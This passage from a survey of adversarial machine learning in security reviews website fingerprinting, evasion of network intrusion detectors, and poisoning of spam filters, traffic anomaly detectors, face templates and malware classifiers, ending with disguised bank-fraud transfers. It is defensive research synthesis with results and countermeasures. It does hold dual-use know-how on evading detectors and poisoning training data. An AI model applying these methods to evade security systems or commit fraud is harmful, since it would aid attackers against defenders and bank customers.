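Suppose a classifier detects 95% of visits to monitored sites, has a false positive rate of 1%, and one visit in 1,000 is to a monitored site. Out of 100,000 visits, 100 are to monitored sites, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 (1%) of the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are right, a precision of about 8.7%. For half of its alarms to be right, it would need a false positive rate below 0.1%.

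Sirinam and Juarez also ran an open-world test of whether their classifier could distinguish visits to the 95 monitored sites from visits to sites absent from its training data. It detected 95.7% of monitored visits with a false positive rate of 0.7%. Because the test contained 9,500 monitored visits and 20,000 others, about 98% of the visits it flagged were to monitored sites. If only one visit in 1,000 were to a monitored site, the same error rates would reduce that share to about 12%.

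Recent papers use more realistic proportions of monitored visits, though these still favor the attacker. Deng and colleagues assumed 20 unmonitored visits for every monitored one. At a precision of 80%, their classifier identified 71.6% of monitored visits, compared with 29.2% for Deep Fingerprinting trained on the same few examples. If all its false positives came from unmonitored visits, its precision would fall to about 7% when one visit in 1,000 is monitored.

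These calculations treat each visit separately, but an eavesdropper can often do better by combining visits. If one user in 1,000 visits a monitored site every day, and false alarms occur independently, two alarms in a row raise the precision in the first example from 8.7% to about 90%. False alarms aren't independent in practice, since a harmless page that resembles a monitored one will resemble it every day. Rahman and colleagues tested a way of combining visits against Mockingbird. Their eavesdropper observed five visits to the same site and kept only the sites that were among the top ten guesses every time. This left only the correct site in 27% or 36% of cases, depending on the setting. An eavesdropper who already suspects somebody also starts with better odds than one in 1,000.

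In the first example, the censor would block 999 legitimate connections (the false positives) to stop 95 forbidden ones. A government that cares about its economy would want a much lower false positive rate, which requires a stricter threshold and lets more disguised traffic through.

Ordinary browsing also makes classification harder. Deng and colleagues tested their classifier on traffic from real Tor users. When it received ten new labelled visits per site each week, its top three guesses included the correct site 79.3% of the time. Without new labels, the rate fell from 80.3% to 67.7% in five weeks. In another test, when the user had two pages open at once, 53.5% of the classifier's top two guesses were right. With five pages open, 23.7% of its top five were right. An evader with no defence therefore has more protection than one would expect from the 98% figure, but not enough to rely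 on against a patient eavesdropper.

### Tor websites and other traffic

There is far more research on Tor websites than on identifying applications, devices or the use of a VPN. Cui and colleagues cite more than 60 studies in their table of fingerprinting classifiers, nearly all of them about Tor, and list six earlier surveys that overlap with theirs. Wu and colleagues cite 16 studies on evading traffic classifiers of any kind. Neither list is complete, but the gap is large. Wu and colleagues also describe their study as the first to systematically test classifiers that use only the first packets, with realistic limits on what the evader can change. They did not test device identification, such as recognising a home security camera from its traffic.

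Studies may concentrate on Tor partly because good public data are available. Khajavi and Wang (2025) and Deng and colleagues (2026) both used the 95-site collection that Sirinam and Juarez recorded for their 2018 paper. Shared data make results easier to compare, but many findings then depend on the same few websites as they were years ago.

The findings don't easily apply to other kinds of traffic. Padding a single packet achieves nothing in Tor, where all cells are already the same size, but it was NetGuise's main way of disguising a tunnel as video streaming. Defences for Tor can add dummy packets because its relays can discard them, but when an app connects directly to its company's server, nothing discards them unless the company sets that up. Results for VPN traffic may not even apply to mobile apps, given NetGuise's live success rates of 33.2% and 5.6%.

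## Network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detector monitors the traffic of a company or household for signs of attack, such as password guessing or a flood of requests meant to overwhelm a server. An intruder trying to evade the detector has less control over the classifier's input than a malware author does, because the intruder only sends packets, and the defender's equipment turns them into the numbers the classifier receives.

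### Flow records

A router copies passing packets to a program called a flow exporter. The exporter groups packets that share a pair of addresses, a pair of ports (numbers that identify the program at each end) and a protocol, and writes a summary of each group, called a flow record. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, give an example of a flow record from a remote login service, with 6 packets and 321 bytes in one direction and 9 packets and 451 bytes in the other. Fuller records add the duration, the smallest, largest and mean packet size, and the gaps between packets. Flow records leave out the contents of packets, so encryption doesn't affect them much, and they take far less space than a trace of every packet.

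A supervised detector learns from records labelled as normal or hostile. An anomaly detector learns only what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when a record differs too much from it. Kitsune, a well-known anomaly detector, uses autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress a record and then try to rebuild it. They rebuild familiar records well and strange ones badly, so the alarm depends on the error:

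error = √(the average over all features of (actual value − rebuilt value)²)

If a record has the values 2 and 5 and the network rebuilds them as 2 and 4, the error is about 0.7. If it rebuilds them as 5 and 1, the error is about 3.5.

Anomaly detectors can catch new kinds of attack but tend to raise more false alarms than supervised detectors, and those that keep learning from live traffic are vulnerable to poisoning. An attacker may evade a supervised detector by making traffic look unlike the attacks in its training data, but must make it look normal to evade an anomaly detector.

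### Flows that cannot exist

Many published attacks skip the packets and edit the flow record directly. But the features in a record depend on one another, for example:

mean packet size = total bytes ÷ number of packets

A flow with 10 packets and 1,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 100 bytes. If an attack changes the mean to 150 bytes and leaves the other features unchanged, no intruder could send the resulting flow, even if the classifier labels it as normal. Ten packets with a mean of 150 bytes would contain 1,500 bytes, not 1,000.

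In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Espindola, Santin and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a neural network on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset from 2015, and attacked 4,788 denial-of-service records that the network had detected. Their gradient attack used full knowledge of the network and could change each feature by up to a tenth of its range. They applied eight checks to each altered record, such as whether the mean packet size lay between the smallest and the largest.

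| Features the attack could change | Records that evaded detection | Evading records with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Data volume | 81.3% | 3,894 of 3,895 |
| Timing | 60.0% | 1,618 of 2,872 |
| Both | 80.8% | 3,865 of 3,871 |

The contradictions in timing arose when the attack gave reply times to flows that had no replies. A simpler gradient attack on timing evaded detection about as often (61.4% of the time) and produced a contradiction in only 58 of 2,942 cases. Attacks on timing may therefore be closer to what an intruder could do, although a record can pass eight checks and still be impossible.

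Espindola and colleagues also altered packets before extracting the flow records. None of those records failed a check, as expected, because the exporter computes every feature from the same packets. The researchers did not measure how often these records evaded the detector.

Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning* that some apparent evasions only distort the class of traffic. For example, a detector isn't wrong to label an edited record of a flood as normal if the record no longer describes a flood.

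### How few attacks reach a network

In the 2021 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, Rosenberg and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of attacks on intrusion detectors and on systems that control physical machinery were end-to-end, meaning that they produced a real input and not just a list of features. Their tables list 16 attacks in these two areas, of which only one, by Kuppa and colleagues, was end-to-end. Kuppa and colleagues attacked seven anomaly detectors by altering recorded traffic, changing only features, such as the sending time, that should not affect what the traffic does. They did not run the altered traffic to confirm that it still did harm.

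In a newer count, Verkerken and colleagues examined 201 papers that tested intrusion detectors against adversarial attacks. They found none in which the attacker simply ran a different command, though one paper, in which the attacker changed a computer's network settings, came close. Only 12 of the papers, about 6%, collected new traffic from a real network. This count and the earlier one measure different things, so they don't show a trend. Verkerken and colleagues also found their papers mainly through a few well-known works and may have missed some. Espindola, Santin and Casimiro (2026) surveyed 94 studies from 2022 to 2025 and likewise reported a persistent bias towards editing features.

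Public datasets help explain this bias. Researchers download traffic recorded on someone else's network, where they can't run new attacks, so they edit the recordings.

### The case that evasion is impractical

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026; first posted in 2023) gives the fullest argument that intruders could rarely carry out such attacks. An intruder can't edit a flow record, because it exists only inside the defender's equipment. They would have to alter packets so that the exporter computes the features they want, usually without knowing which features the detector uses. They have little control over some features, such as the number of packets in the target's replies. Altering a packet's header may cause the destination to discard it, and altering its contents may stop the attack from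 working.

Intruders also have trouble querying the detector. It sends its alerts to security staff, not to whoever sent the traffic, so score-based and label-only attacks don't get the outputs they need. elShehaby and Matrawy add that an intruder with enough control of the detector to read its output could use trial and error and wouldn't need gradients. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) had already criticised papers that assume complete knowledge of the detector or an unlimited number of unnoticed trials.

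Finally, they argue that even an intruder who obtained a copy of the detector would soon have an outdated one. To test this, they trained three detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset divided by day, and retrained them daily on a random sample of all the data so far. They then attacked each detector with gradients from the current model and with gradients one or two days old. The table shows the share of hostile flows detected under a strong gradient attack.

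| Detector | No attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

elShehaby and Matrawy emphasise accuracy, which gives a different picture because they also altered the legitimate traffic, something no evader would do. The convolutional network's accuracy fell to 58.4% with current gradients, but most of its errors were false alarms on altered legitimate flows.

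Retraining clearly weakened the outdated attacks, though those using two-day-old gradients still got about 14% of hostile flows past the fully connected network. The experiment covers three days of one dataset. In McFadden and colleagues' Android malware tests, by contrast, monthly retraining alone barely weakened a white-box attack.

### A one-character change

Verkerken and colleagues agree that most intruders can't edit packets inside a router, but point out that an intruder can run a slightly different command on a computer they already control. The intruder doesn't need to query or access the model, and only has to guess which attacks the detector has learned.

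The researchers tested the idea on a home network with more than 35 active devices, with the owners' permission. They ran a password-guessing program against a login server in two forms. The commands differed by one character, which changed how the program spread its guesses over connections. They recorded the real traffic and trained five types of classifier on normal traffic and one form of the attack. All five detected that form almost perfectly, with almost no false alarms. The table shows how much of the form left out of training they detected.

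| Classifier | Trained on the first form, tested on the second | Trained on the second form, tested on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 49% | 100% |
| Deep neural network | 0% | 100% |

The change is tiny in problem space but large in feature space. For example, flows from one form lasted more than four times as long as flows from the other. Gradient attacks usually keep feature changes small, so they would not have explored a change like this.

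In further tests with simulated traffic and classifiers trained on two public datasets, Verkerken and colleagues made the connection slower and less reliable, which requires administrator rights. Only one of ten classifiers failed completely, and the others still detected at least 73% of the flows. Switching to a different password-guessing program worked better, even though it needs no special rights. With one such program, six of the ten classifiers detected under 2.2% of the flows, while the other four detected over 89%.

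They also tried to reproduce the one-character change by editing flow records. They scaled the packet and byte counts and updated all dependent features, so the records were internally consistent. But three of the five classifiers recognised none of these records, even though they had trained on real traffic from the form of the attack the records were meant to imitate. An edited record can therefore be internally consistent and still differ from what the network would produce.

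A classifier trained on both forms of the attack would probably catch both, since each was easy to detect after training on it. But adding other attacks to the training data doesn't necessarily help. On a dataset from 2017, gradient-boosted trees trained only on this attack caught 98.6% of the new form, while the same type of model trained on every attack in the dataset caught less than 0.1%. The main experiments used supervised classifiers. An anomaly detector might have flagged both forms, because rapid password guessing differs from ordinary use.

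### Blind changes and surrogates

elShehaby and Matrawy accept that simple changes are the most practical kind of evasion. They describe a 2024 study in which Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi added random padding to packets without any knowledge of the detector. Retraining would probably not stop this, because it doesn't rely on gradients. But the effect varied between classifiers, and padding sometimes made hostile flows easier to detect. An intruder who receives no feedback can't tell which has happened.

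*Adv-Bot*, a 2023 study of botnet traffic, trained surrogate models and altered the duration, packet count and byte count of the real traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy object that the study gave the attacker half of the target's training data, far more than an intruder could collect by listening to the network. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes a program that predicts a flow's features while the flow is still in progress and chooses changes to the packets it has yet to send, so unlike Mockingbird, it doesn't need the whole trace in advance. It evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time.

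The two sides largely agree that real intruders are unlikely to use gradients, but they disagree about how much this should reassure defenders. If a detector recognises only the exact command in its training data, an intruder can evade it without computing anything, and may do so by accident. None of these studies shows how often intruders evade detectors in working networks.

### Whether fewer features help

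In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy asked whether a simpler detector would resist gradient attacks without added defences. They tested about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, varying the number of layers, the number of features and the activation function, which determines how each neuron responds to its input.

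Networks were harder to attack when they had fewer layers and when they used about 30 features instead of the full 123. Cutting the features to 12 made the networks easier to attack again, apparently because each remaining feature mattered so much that a small change could alter the result. It also lowered the simplest network's F1 on unaltered traffic from 99.5 to 96.0.

Attackers who could change features by up to half a standard deviation succeeded less than 30% of the time against a network with one hidden layer and 30 features. They succeeded more than 50% of the time against one deeper network and more than 60% against another, though both used all the features and had undergone adversarial training. Because the small network differed from the other two in depth, features and training, this comparison doesn't show that adversarial training would be useless for it.

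ReLU, the best activation function in elShehaby and Matrawy's study, outputs zero for any negative input, so its gradient there is zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow. elShehaby and Matrawy call this gradient masking and count it as an advantage. But it may only hide the weakness from gradient attacks, since an attacker could compute the changes on a surrogate model with a different activation function. Šrndić and Laskov's PDF detector had seemed safe for a similar reason until researchers used an attack that suited it. All the attacks in elShehaby and Matrawy's study edited features directly, and they left attacks limited to traffic that could really occur for later work.

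Choosing features that an intruder can't easily change may therefore matter more than reducing their number. elShehaby and Matrawy have separately proposed this, along with a score for how easily an intruder can alter each feature in real traffic.

### What the standard datasets do to the results

Rosenberg and colleagues listed nine intrusion studies and judged that five used data unrepresentative of current threats, mainly NSL-KDD, which derives from traffic simulated in 1998. Many later studies use CICIDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, whose original releases contained wrong labels and miscalculated features. Such errors can distort tests of robustness as well as accuracy. If hostile flows are labeled "normal", the classifier learns to pass similar flows, and an attack that produces one will seem more powerful than it is.

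A few outliers can also change how large an attack a test allows. elShehaby and Matrawy found four records, among millions in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, in which the largest reply packet was around 6,000 bytes. Removing such outliers reduced the feature's range from 6,000 bytes to 1,500. If a test limits changes to a tenth of each feature's range, as Espindola and colleagues did, those few records would raise the limit from 150 bytes to 600.

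Newer datasets also have more features. UNSW-NB15 has more than 40, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has about 80, and a 2025 version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has more than 300. Each extra feature gives a gradient attack another number to change, so a detector may seem less robust on a newer dataset even if intruders have no new ways to change the traffic.

The datasets also contain too little variety within each type of attack. CICIDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 include only one of the two forms of password guessing that Verkerken and colleagues compared. A detector that catches over 99% of that form may have learned to recognize only one program run in one way. Studies that make small changes to these records stay close to that one example, so a detector can pass their tests and still miss the same attack when an intruder runs the program differently.

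## Poisoning systems that keep learning

Operators regularly retrain security classifiers to keep up with concept drift as malware and spam change, networks grow and faces age. Many of the new training examples come from outsiders, which gives attackers a chance to poison the training data.

### Where the labels come from

| System | New training examples | Who or what labels them | What an outsider can influence |
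|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Incoming mail | Users, by reporting or correcting | The text of the messages they send |
| Malware detector | Files from shared collections | A pool of antivirus scanners | Which files they upload |
| Traffic anomaly detector | Last week's traffic | Nobody: traffic that raised no alarm counts as normal | The traffic they send |
| Face recognition | Samples from accepted logins | The system's own match score | The samples they show the camera |

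Malware detectors depend most heavily on data from strangers. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files and find it especially hard to cover the variety of harmless software, so they rely on platforms where anybody can upload a file.

Outsiders usually can't choose the labels, but the attacks on spam filters and malware detectors described below work even when every label is correct.

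### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Like the naive Bayes filters described earlier, SpamBayes scores a message by its words. Leaving out an adjustment for rare words, the score is:

word score = share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

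The filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

The attacker sends emails filled with words that legitimate mail is likely to contain. The recipients correctly mark these emails as spam. When the filter is next retrained, perhaps a week later, it gives every word in them a higher spam score, and legitimate messages that use those words start to look like spam.

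Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in one spam message and 20 legitimate ones. Its score is about 0.05, a strong sign of legitimate mail. After the filter learns from 101 attack emails containing the word, the score is 0.83. A word that appears in 25 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones also starts at about 0.05, but the same attack raises it only to 0.20. The attack therefore harms the filter mainly through less common words, such as names and technical terms.

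Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports the results of adding 101 attack emails (1% of the total) to 10,000 training messages.

| Words in each attack email | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible word (a theoretical limit) | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent words from online discussion groups | 37% |
| 25,000 most frequent words from the same groups | 19% |
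| An English dictionary of 98,568 words | 18% |

The discussion groups were a better source than the dictionary because they included slang and common misspellings. An attacker doesn't need access to the filter, or to know anything about the victim except the language they write in.

The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the emails are enormous. At 2% of messages, the dictionary version contained seven times as many words as all the original training mail. An operator could refuse to learn from very long messages, but the attacker could then split the dictionary across more emails.

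### Blocking one particular message

In the targeted version, the attacker wants the victim to miss a specific email. For example, a company bidding for a contract could send the customer spam containing the names of its competitors, their products and their staff, so that the filter blocks the competitors' bids. These attack emails can be ordinary in length.

In Nelson's tests, the attacker knew half the words in the target message. With 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter classified the target as spam or unsure more than 90% of the time. The tests used only targets with more than 100 words.

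Nelson also considered an attack that gets spam delivered by first sending harmless text, such as newspaper articles, with the same technical headers as the later spam. If users leave these messages marked as legitimate, the filter learns to treat those headers as a sign of legitimate mail. Nelson found this less plausible than the other attacks because it depends on users failing to report unwanted mail.

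### Testing a message before learning from it

The main defence is Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For each new message, the defender trains one small filter with it and another without it, then compares their errors on messages with known labels. If the message causes many more errors, the defender leaves it out of the training data.

Nelson and colleagues trained on 20 messages, tested on 50 and repeated the comparison five times for each candidate email. Each dictionary attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these two values caught all the attack emails and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. However, the gap is not wide and the test was small.

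RONI failed against the targeted attack. The attack emails are designed to make the filter misclassify a future message, so they barely change how it classifies the test messages.

Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's thresholds after each retraining, because the attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam, but even a 1% attack made it label almost all spam as unsure.

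### Stretching a network's idea of normal

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied a detector that watches for floods of traffic crossing a large network. The network, Abilene, connected 12 sites in the United States by 144 possible routes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on many links rises and falls together over a day, for instance, so a few such patterns describe most of what happens. The detector treated the four strongest patterns as normal and split each measurement in two:

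measured traffic = part explained by the normal patterns + remainder

It raised an alarm if the squared size of the remainder exceeded a threshold.

An attacker who plans to flood one route spends a week sending extra traffic along it, in amounts that vary a lot. PCA's patterns follow variation in the traffic, so one of them tilts towards that route. Suppose a flood would have left a remainder of 10, or 100 when squared. If the pattern tilts by 60 degrees towards the flood, the remainder falls to 5 and its square to 25. A detector with a threshold of 50 for the squared remainder would then miss the flood.

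Before poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. An attacker who knew only the current traffic on one link, and added more when it was already busy, raised this to 28% while increasing traffic on the affected links by 10% on average. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), which describes an earlier version of the experiment, reported 24%. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38%, but Rubinstein and colleagues consider that much knowledge unrealistic.

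An attacker can add the traffic gradually. The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything that raised an alarm. Each week's added traffic makes the detector less likely to flag the next week's. When the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks, and it rejected only about 5% of the added traffic. This test used simulated traffic, because the real traffic changed too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently even without an attack.

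Poisoning can also make a network defence block legitimate traffic. Nelson and colleagues describe an earlier attack on Autograph, a system that writes blocking rules from suspicious traffic. The attacker first behaves suspiciously, then sends traffic that resembles ordinary use, so that Autograph writes rules that block ordinary users.

### A detector built on medians

PCA measures variation in a way that gives extreme values great weight. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced this measure with the median absolute deviation:

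MAD = the median of |value − median of all values|

For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.6. If an attacker changes the 5 to 100, the MAD is still 1, but the standard deviation rises to about 44. The new detector, Antidote, looks for patterns with a large MAD and also uses medians to set its alarm threshold.

Nelson reports that, for the same amount of added traffic, attackers evaded Antidote about half as often as they evaded the original PCA detector, and that the two detectors performed similarly without poisoning. The attack that used full knowledge of the network was the strongest against PCA but the weakest against Antidote. Rubinstein and colleagues had designed that attack for PCA, however, so an attacker who designed one for Antidote might do better.

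### Moving a face template towards an impostor

Some biometric systems update a user's template after each confident match, to keep up with ageing. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012), showed how an impostor could use these updates to replace the victim's template with their own. The impostor would show the camera a series of printed faces that gradually shifted from the victim's likeness towards the impostor's, until the impostor could log in with their own face.

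The template in this system is an average of n images, which it updates as follows:

new template = old template + (new sample − old template) ÷ n

The system updates the template only if the sample lies within a distance d of it, so one login can move the template by at most d ÷ n. If the impostor's face is a distance D from the template at the start, the attack needs at least n × D ÷ d logins. With n = 10 and D twice as large as d, it needs at least 20.

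The same attack takes far more logins, about 64, if the template averages every sample it has ever accepted. n grows with each login, so each step is smaller than the last. This version is safer, but it adapts more slowly to real changes in the user's face.

Biggio and colleagues simulated the attack on 40 people, with each person attacking each of the others. With n fixed at 10, most attacks were complete after 10 to 20 logins, but the impostor benefited well before that. The system accepted a random impostor's own face about 1% of the time at the start, 10% to 20% of the time after five poisoned logins, and close to 50% of the time for most victims after ten. After five logins, the victims could still get in about as often as before, so they would have had little reason to suspect anything.

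In the simulation, the impostor knew everything about the system and the victim's template, and the victim never logged in during the attack. The face matcher was also weak, rejecting several genuine users more than half the time. The threshold for updates was so strict that most users' templates never changed in ordinary use, yet it didn't stop the attack. In *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) report that the attack also works on other matchers, on systems that store several templates per person, and under more realistic conditions.

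### Backdoors in shared malware collections

Severi and colleagues describe a way to poison a malware classifier using only correctly labeled programs. The attacker adds a mark to harmless programs and uploads them to a shared collection. Antivirus scanners correctly label them harmless, and a security company trains its classifier on them. The classifier learns to treat the mark as evidence that a program is harmless. The attacker then puts the same mark on malware so that the classifier will accept it.

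The mark is a combination of feature values, such as particular numbers in a file's header. Attackers choose it using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushes a model towards classifying a file as malicious or harmless. They can set influential features to whatever values work best. They can also use values that already occur together in real harmless programs, which makes the poisoned files harder to find.

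Severi and colleagues tested this on EMBER's Windows data with 6,000 marked programs, 1% of the training set. The table gives results for a classifier built from decision trees. It caught all the malware before the mark was added. The last column shows how many poisoned files an outlier filter found when it examined only the 32 most important features.

| What the attacker could change | Marked malware still detected | Poisoned files found |
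|---|---|---|
| 8 features, chosen freely from 2,351 | under 3% | not reported |
| 17 features that a tool can edit in real programs | 56% | 6,000 of 6,000 |
| The same 17, with values that occur together in harmless programs | 83% | 204 of 6,000 |

The other rows are closer to what an attacker could do than the first, which shows an almost perfect attack. The mark that let 44% of malware through was easy to filter out, though this also discarded about 11,500 harmless files. The mark that the filter missed let only 17% through. In all cases the attack hardly changed the classifier's accuracy on unmarked files, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal it.

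Severi and colleagues also ran samples of the marked programs. The harmless ones all kept their label, but only 61% to 66% of the marked malware still behaved maliciously. The attack also worked on other file types. With 2% of the training data poisoned, a Drebin-style Android detector caught 42.9% of marked malware.

Poisoning even 1% of the training data is difficult in practice. If a company trains on 10 million files, the attacker must supply 100,000 programs and get the company to select them. Severi and colleagues assume the attacker knows which features the classifier uses, but not necessarily the model. An attacker who had a surrogate model and a fifth of the training data, and could edit only 17 features, reduced detection by about 11 percentage points at 1% poisoning and 40 points at 4%.

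### Malware poisoning research in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers each examine one of the attacker's choices. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) studies how the values in the mark affect both the attack's success and the chance that a filter finds the poisoned files, a trade-off that also appears in Severi and colleagues' results. *RAMP* (2026) examines which harmless programs to poison and cites earlier findings that the attack is stronger with programs that are hard to learn or resemble malware. A likely reason is that such programs contain little other evidence of being harmless, so the classifier relies more on the mark.

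*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) tests backdoors against classifiers paired with drift detectors, which flag files that look unlike the training data. Backdoors in Android data succeeded more than 99% of the time against the classifier alone when the attacker could change 500 features. Severi and colleagues limited the attacker to 17 or 30 features, so the 99% rate is weak evidence of how well the attack would work with functioning apps.

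Other attacks need to contaminate much more of the training data. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a backdoor that made a detector miss over 80% of the malware of selected types, but only after the attacker had contaminated 15% of the data.

### Access, persistence and visibility

| Attack | Access needed | How long it lasts | What the defender could notice |
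|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary attack on spam filter | An email address to write to | While the emails stay in the training data | Huge emails, then missing mail |
| Added traffic | A router or computers where traffic enters the network | Until the detector retrains on a clean week | More traffic on some links |
| Face template | The camera, and fake faces that it accepts | Until the victim enrols again | Repeated logins, then a locked-out victim |
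| Malware backdoor | An account on a shared collection, and many programs | While the files stay in the training data | Very little, if the mark resembles ordinary values |

The dictionary attack is the easiest to carry out but the hardest to hide, because it works by causing errors that users see. The malware backdoor takes far more preparation, but it causes no visible errors until the attacker uses it, and the same mark can then protect many pieces of malware.

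A week of clean traffic removes the poison from the network detector, because the detector retrains from scratch on the latest week's data. The face system can't recover this way once its template has moved far enough, because it then rejects the victim's own face, and the victim's logins can no longer move the template back.

### Concern among practitioners

Severi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had come to see poisoning as one of the most relevant threats to models in commercial use, while research on malware detectors had concentrated on evasion. The gap may exist partly because poisoning takes more computation to study. A researcher can test thousands of evasions on one finished model, but must retrain the model to test each poisoned dataset. Rubinstein and colleagues, for example, built 144 training sets for every level of added traffic. The concern is reasonable even without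 many studies, since a company that trains on uploaded files can't check most of them by hand.

Some practitioners responded quickly to the early work. In April 2008, Justin Mason suggested on the SpamBayes mailing list that RONI might be worth adding to the filter. Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he already did something similar by intuition when training his filter by hand.

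Evidence that criminals poison classifiers is harder to find in these studies. Nelson reproduces four real emails that resemble dictionary or targeted attacks. None contains an advertisement, and three are full of rare words that a filter would probably learn to associate with spam. But the senders may instead have been testing which words get past a filter, as in Lowd and Meek's experiments.

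## Fraud, industrial control, malicious domain names and insider threats

Banks' fraud detectors and the alarm systems of industrial plants mostly use tabular data, or rows of numbers, much like the flow records that intrusion detectors use. An attacker can usually set a few of the numbers directly, while the others are fixed or determined by the rest.

### Fixed and linked features

Most research on tabular attacks now recognises this problem but deals with only part of it. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and records which limits on the attacker each one respected. Some features, such as a loan applicant's date of birth, can't change at all. Others must stay within a valid range, such as an age, which has to be a plausible whole number. Features can also depend on one another, as they do in flow records.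 For example, an applicant's total debt has to equal the sum of the separate debts. Forty-four of the 53 studies respected at least one of these limits, but only 13 respected all of them. Attacks that generate complete rows with a neural network have particular trouble respecting them, and in one test cited in the review, up to 99% of generated rows broke at least one rule.

All 53 studies reported how often the attack succeeded, but only 19 tested it against a defended model. Almost none measured what the attacker gained. The exception was a study of an attack on credit scoring, which calculated how much money the bank would lose.

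Only five of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues counted concern finance. They excluded attacks that change an object before the classifier computes its features, which omits some of the most realistic bank experiments. With those and some newer papers, there are at least ten experiments on fraud and credit scoring.

### Disguising bank transfers

An online transfer contains an amount, a time, the recipient's account number and the network address it came from. The bank combines these with the customer's past transfers to compute features such as the number of transfers that day, their total and average, and whether the recipient is new. A fraudster who has taken over the account can freely choose only the amount and the time. The money must go to an account the fraudster can use, and the fraudster can't change the record of past transfers.

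Suppose the customer has already made three transfers today, worth €300 in total. A fraudulent transfer of €2,500 raises the count to 4, the total to €2,800 and the average to €700. A gradient attack on the features might produce a count of 2 and a total of €2,600, which the detector would accept, but no new transfer can reduce the count.

Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, built a tool that disguises fraud as a customer's ordinary payments, and confirmed on data from a large Italian bank that such attacks are feasible. In a later, broader test, *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, assumed that the fraudster had used malware or phishing to get into the account and read a month of past transfers. The fraudster also had an old set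 of bank transfers and used it to train a surrogate fraud detector, then sent only transfers that the surrogate had classified as legitimate.

The researchers attacked six detectors, including Banksealer, which their partner bank was using. They used real transfers from 2014 and 2015. The bank had removed all fraud from the data, so the researchers designed artificial frauds with the help of banking experts. The table shows the results for a fraudster who knew nothing about the detector and planned 20 transfers of €2,500 from each victim.

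| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Disguised transfers missed | Victims for whom the detector noticed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63% | 93% |
| Random forest with analysts' feedback | 10.3% | 54% | 100% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 6.4% | 80% | 69% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85% | 44% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Banksealer | 88.5% | 95% | 6% |

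The disguise worked well on individual transfers but much less well on whole attacks. A single alarm can be enough for the bank to freeze the account. The surrogate approved about 12 of the 20 planned transfers per victim. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, missed 63% of the disguised transfers but detected the attack on 93% of victims. When the fraudster planned five transfers of €15,000 instead, the random forest missed about the same share of transfers but detected the attack on only 68% of victims.

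Banksealer missed 95% of the disguised frauds, but it also missed 88.5% of ordinary ones, so the result shows little about how well the disguise worked. The researchers had kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly flagged transactions from abroad.

The abstract gives evasion rates of 60% to 100%, but some of the detailed results are as low as 45%. Access to the bank's training data did not help the fraudster much. The success rate was 100% when the fraudster had a copy of the detector, but this follows from the method, since the fraudster sent only transfers that the copy had accepted.

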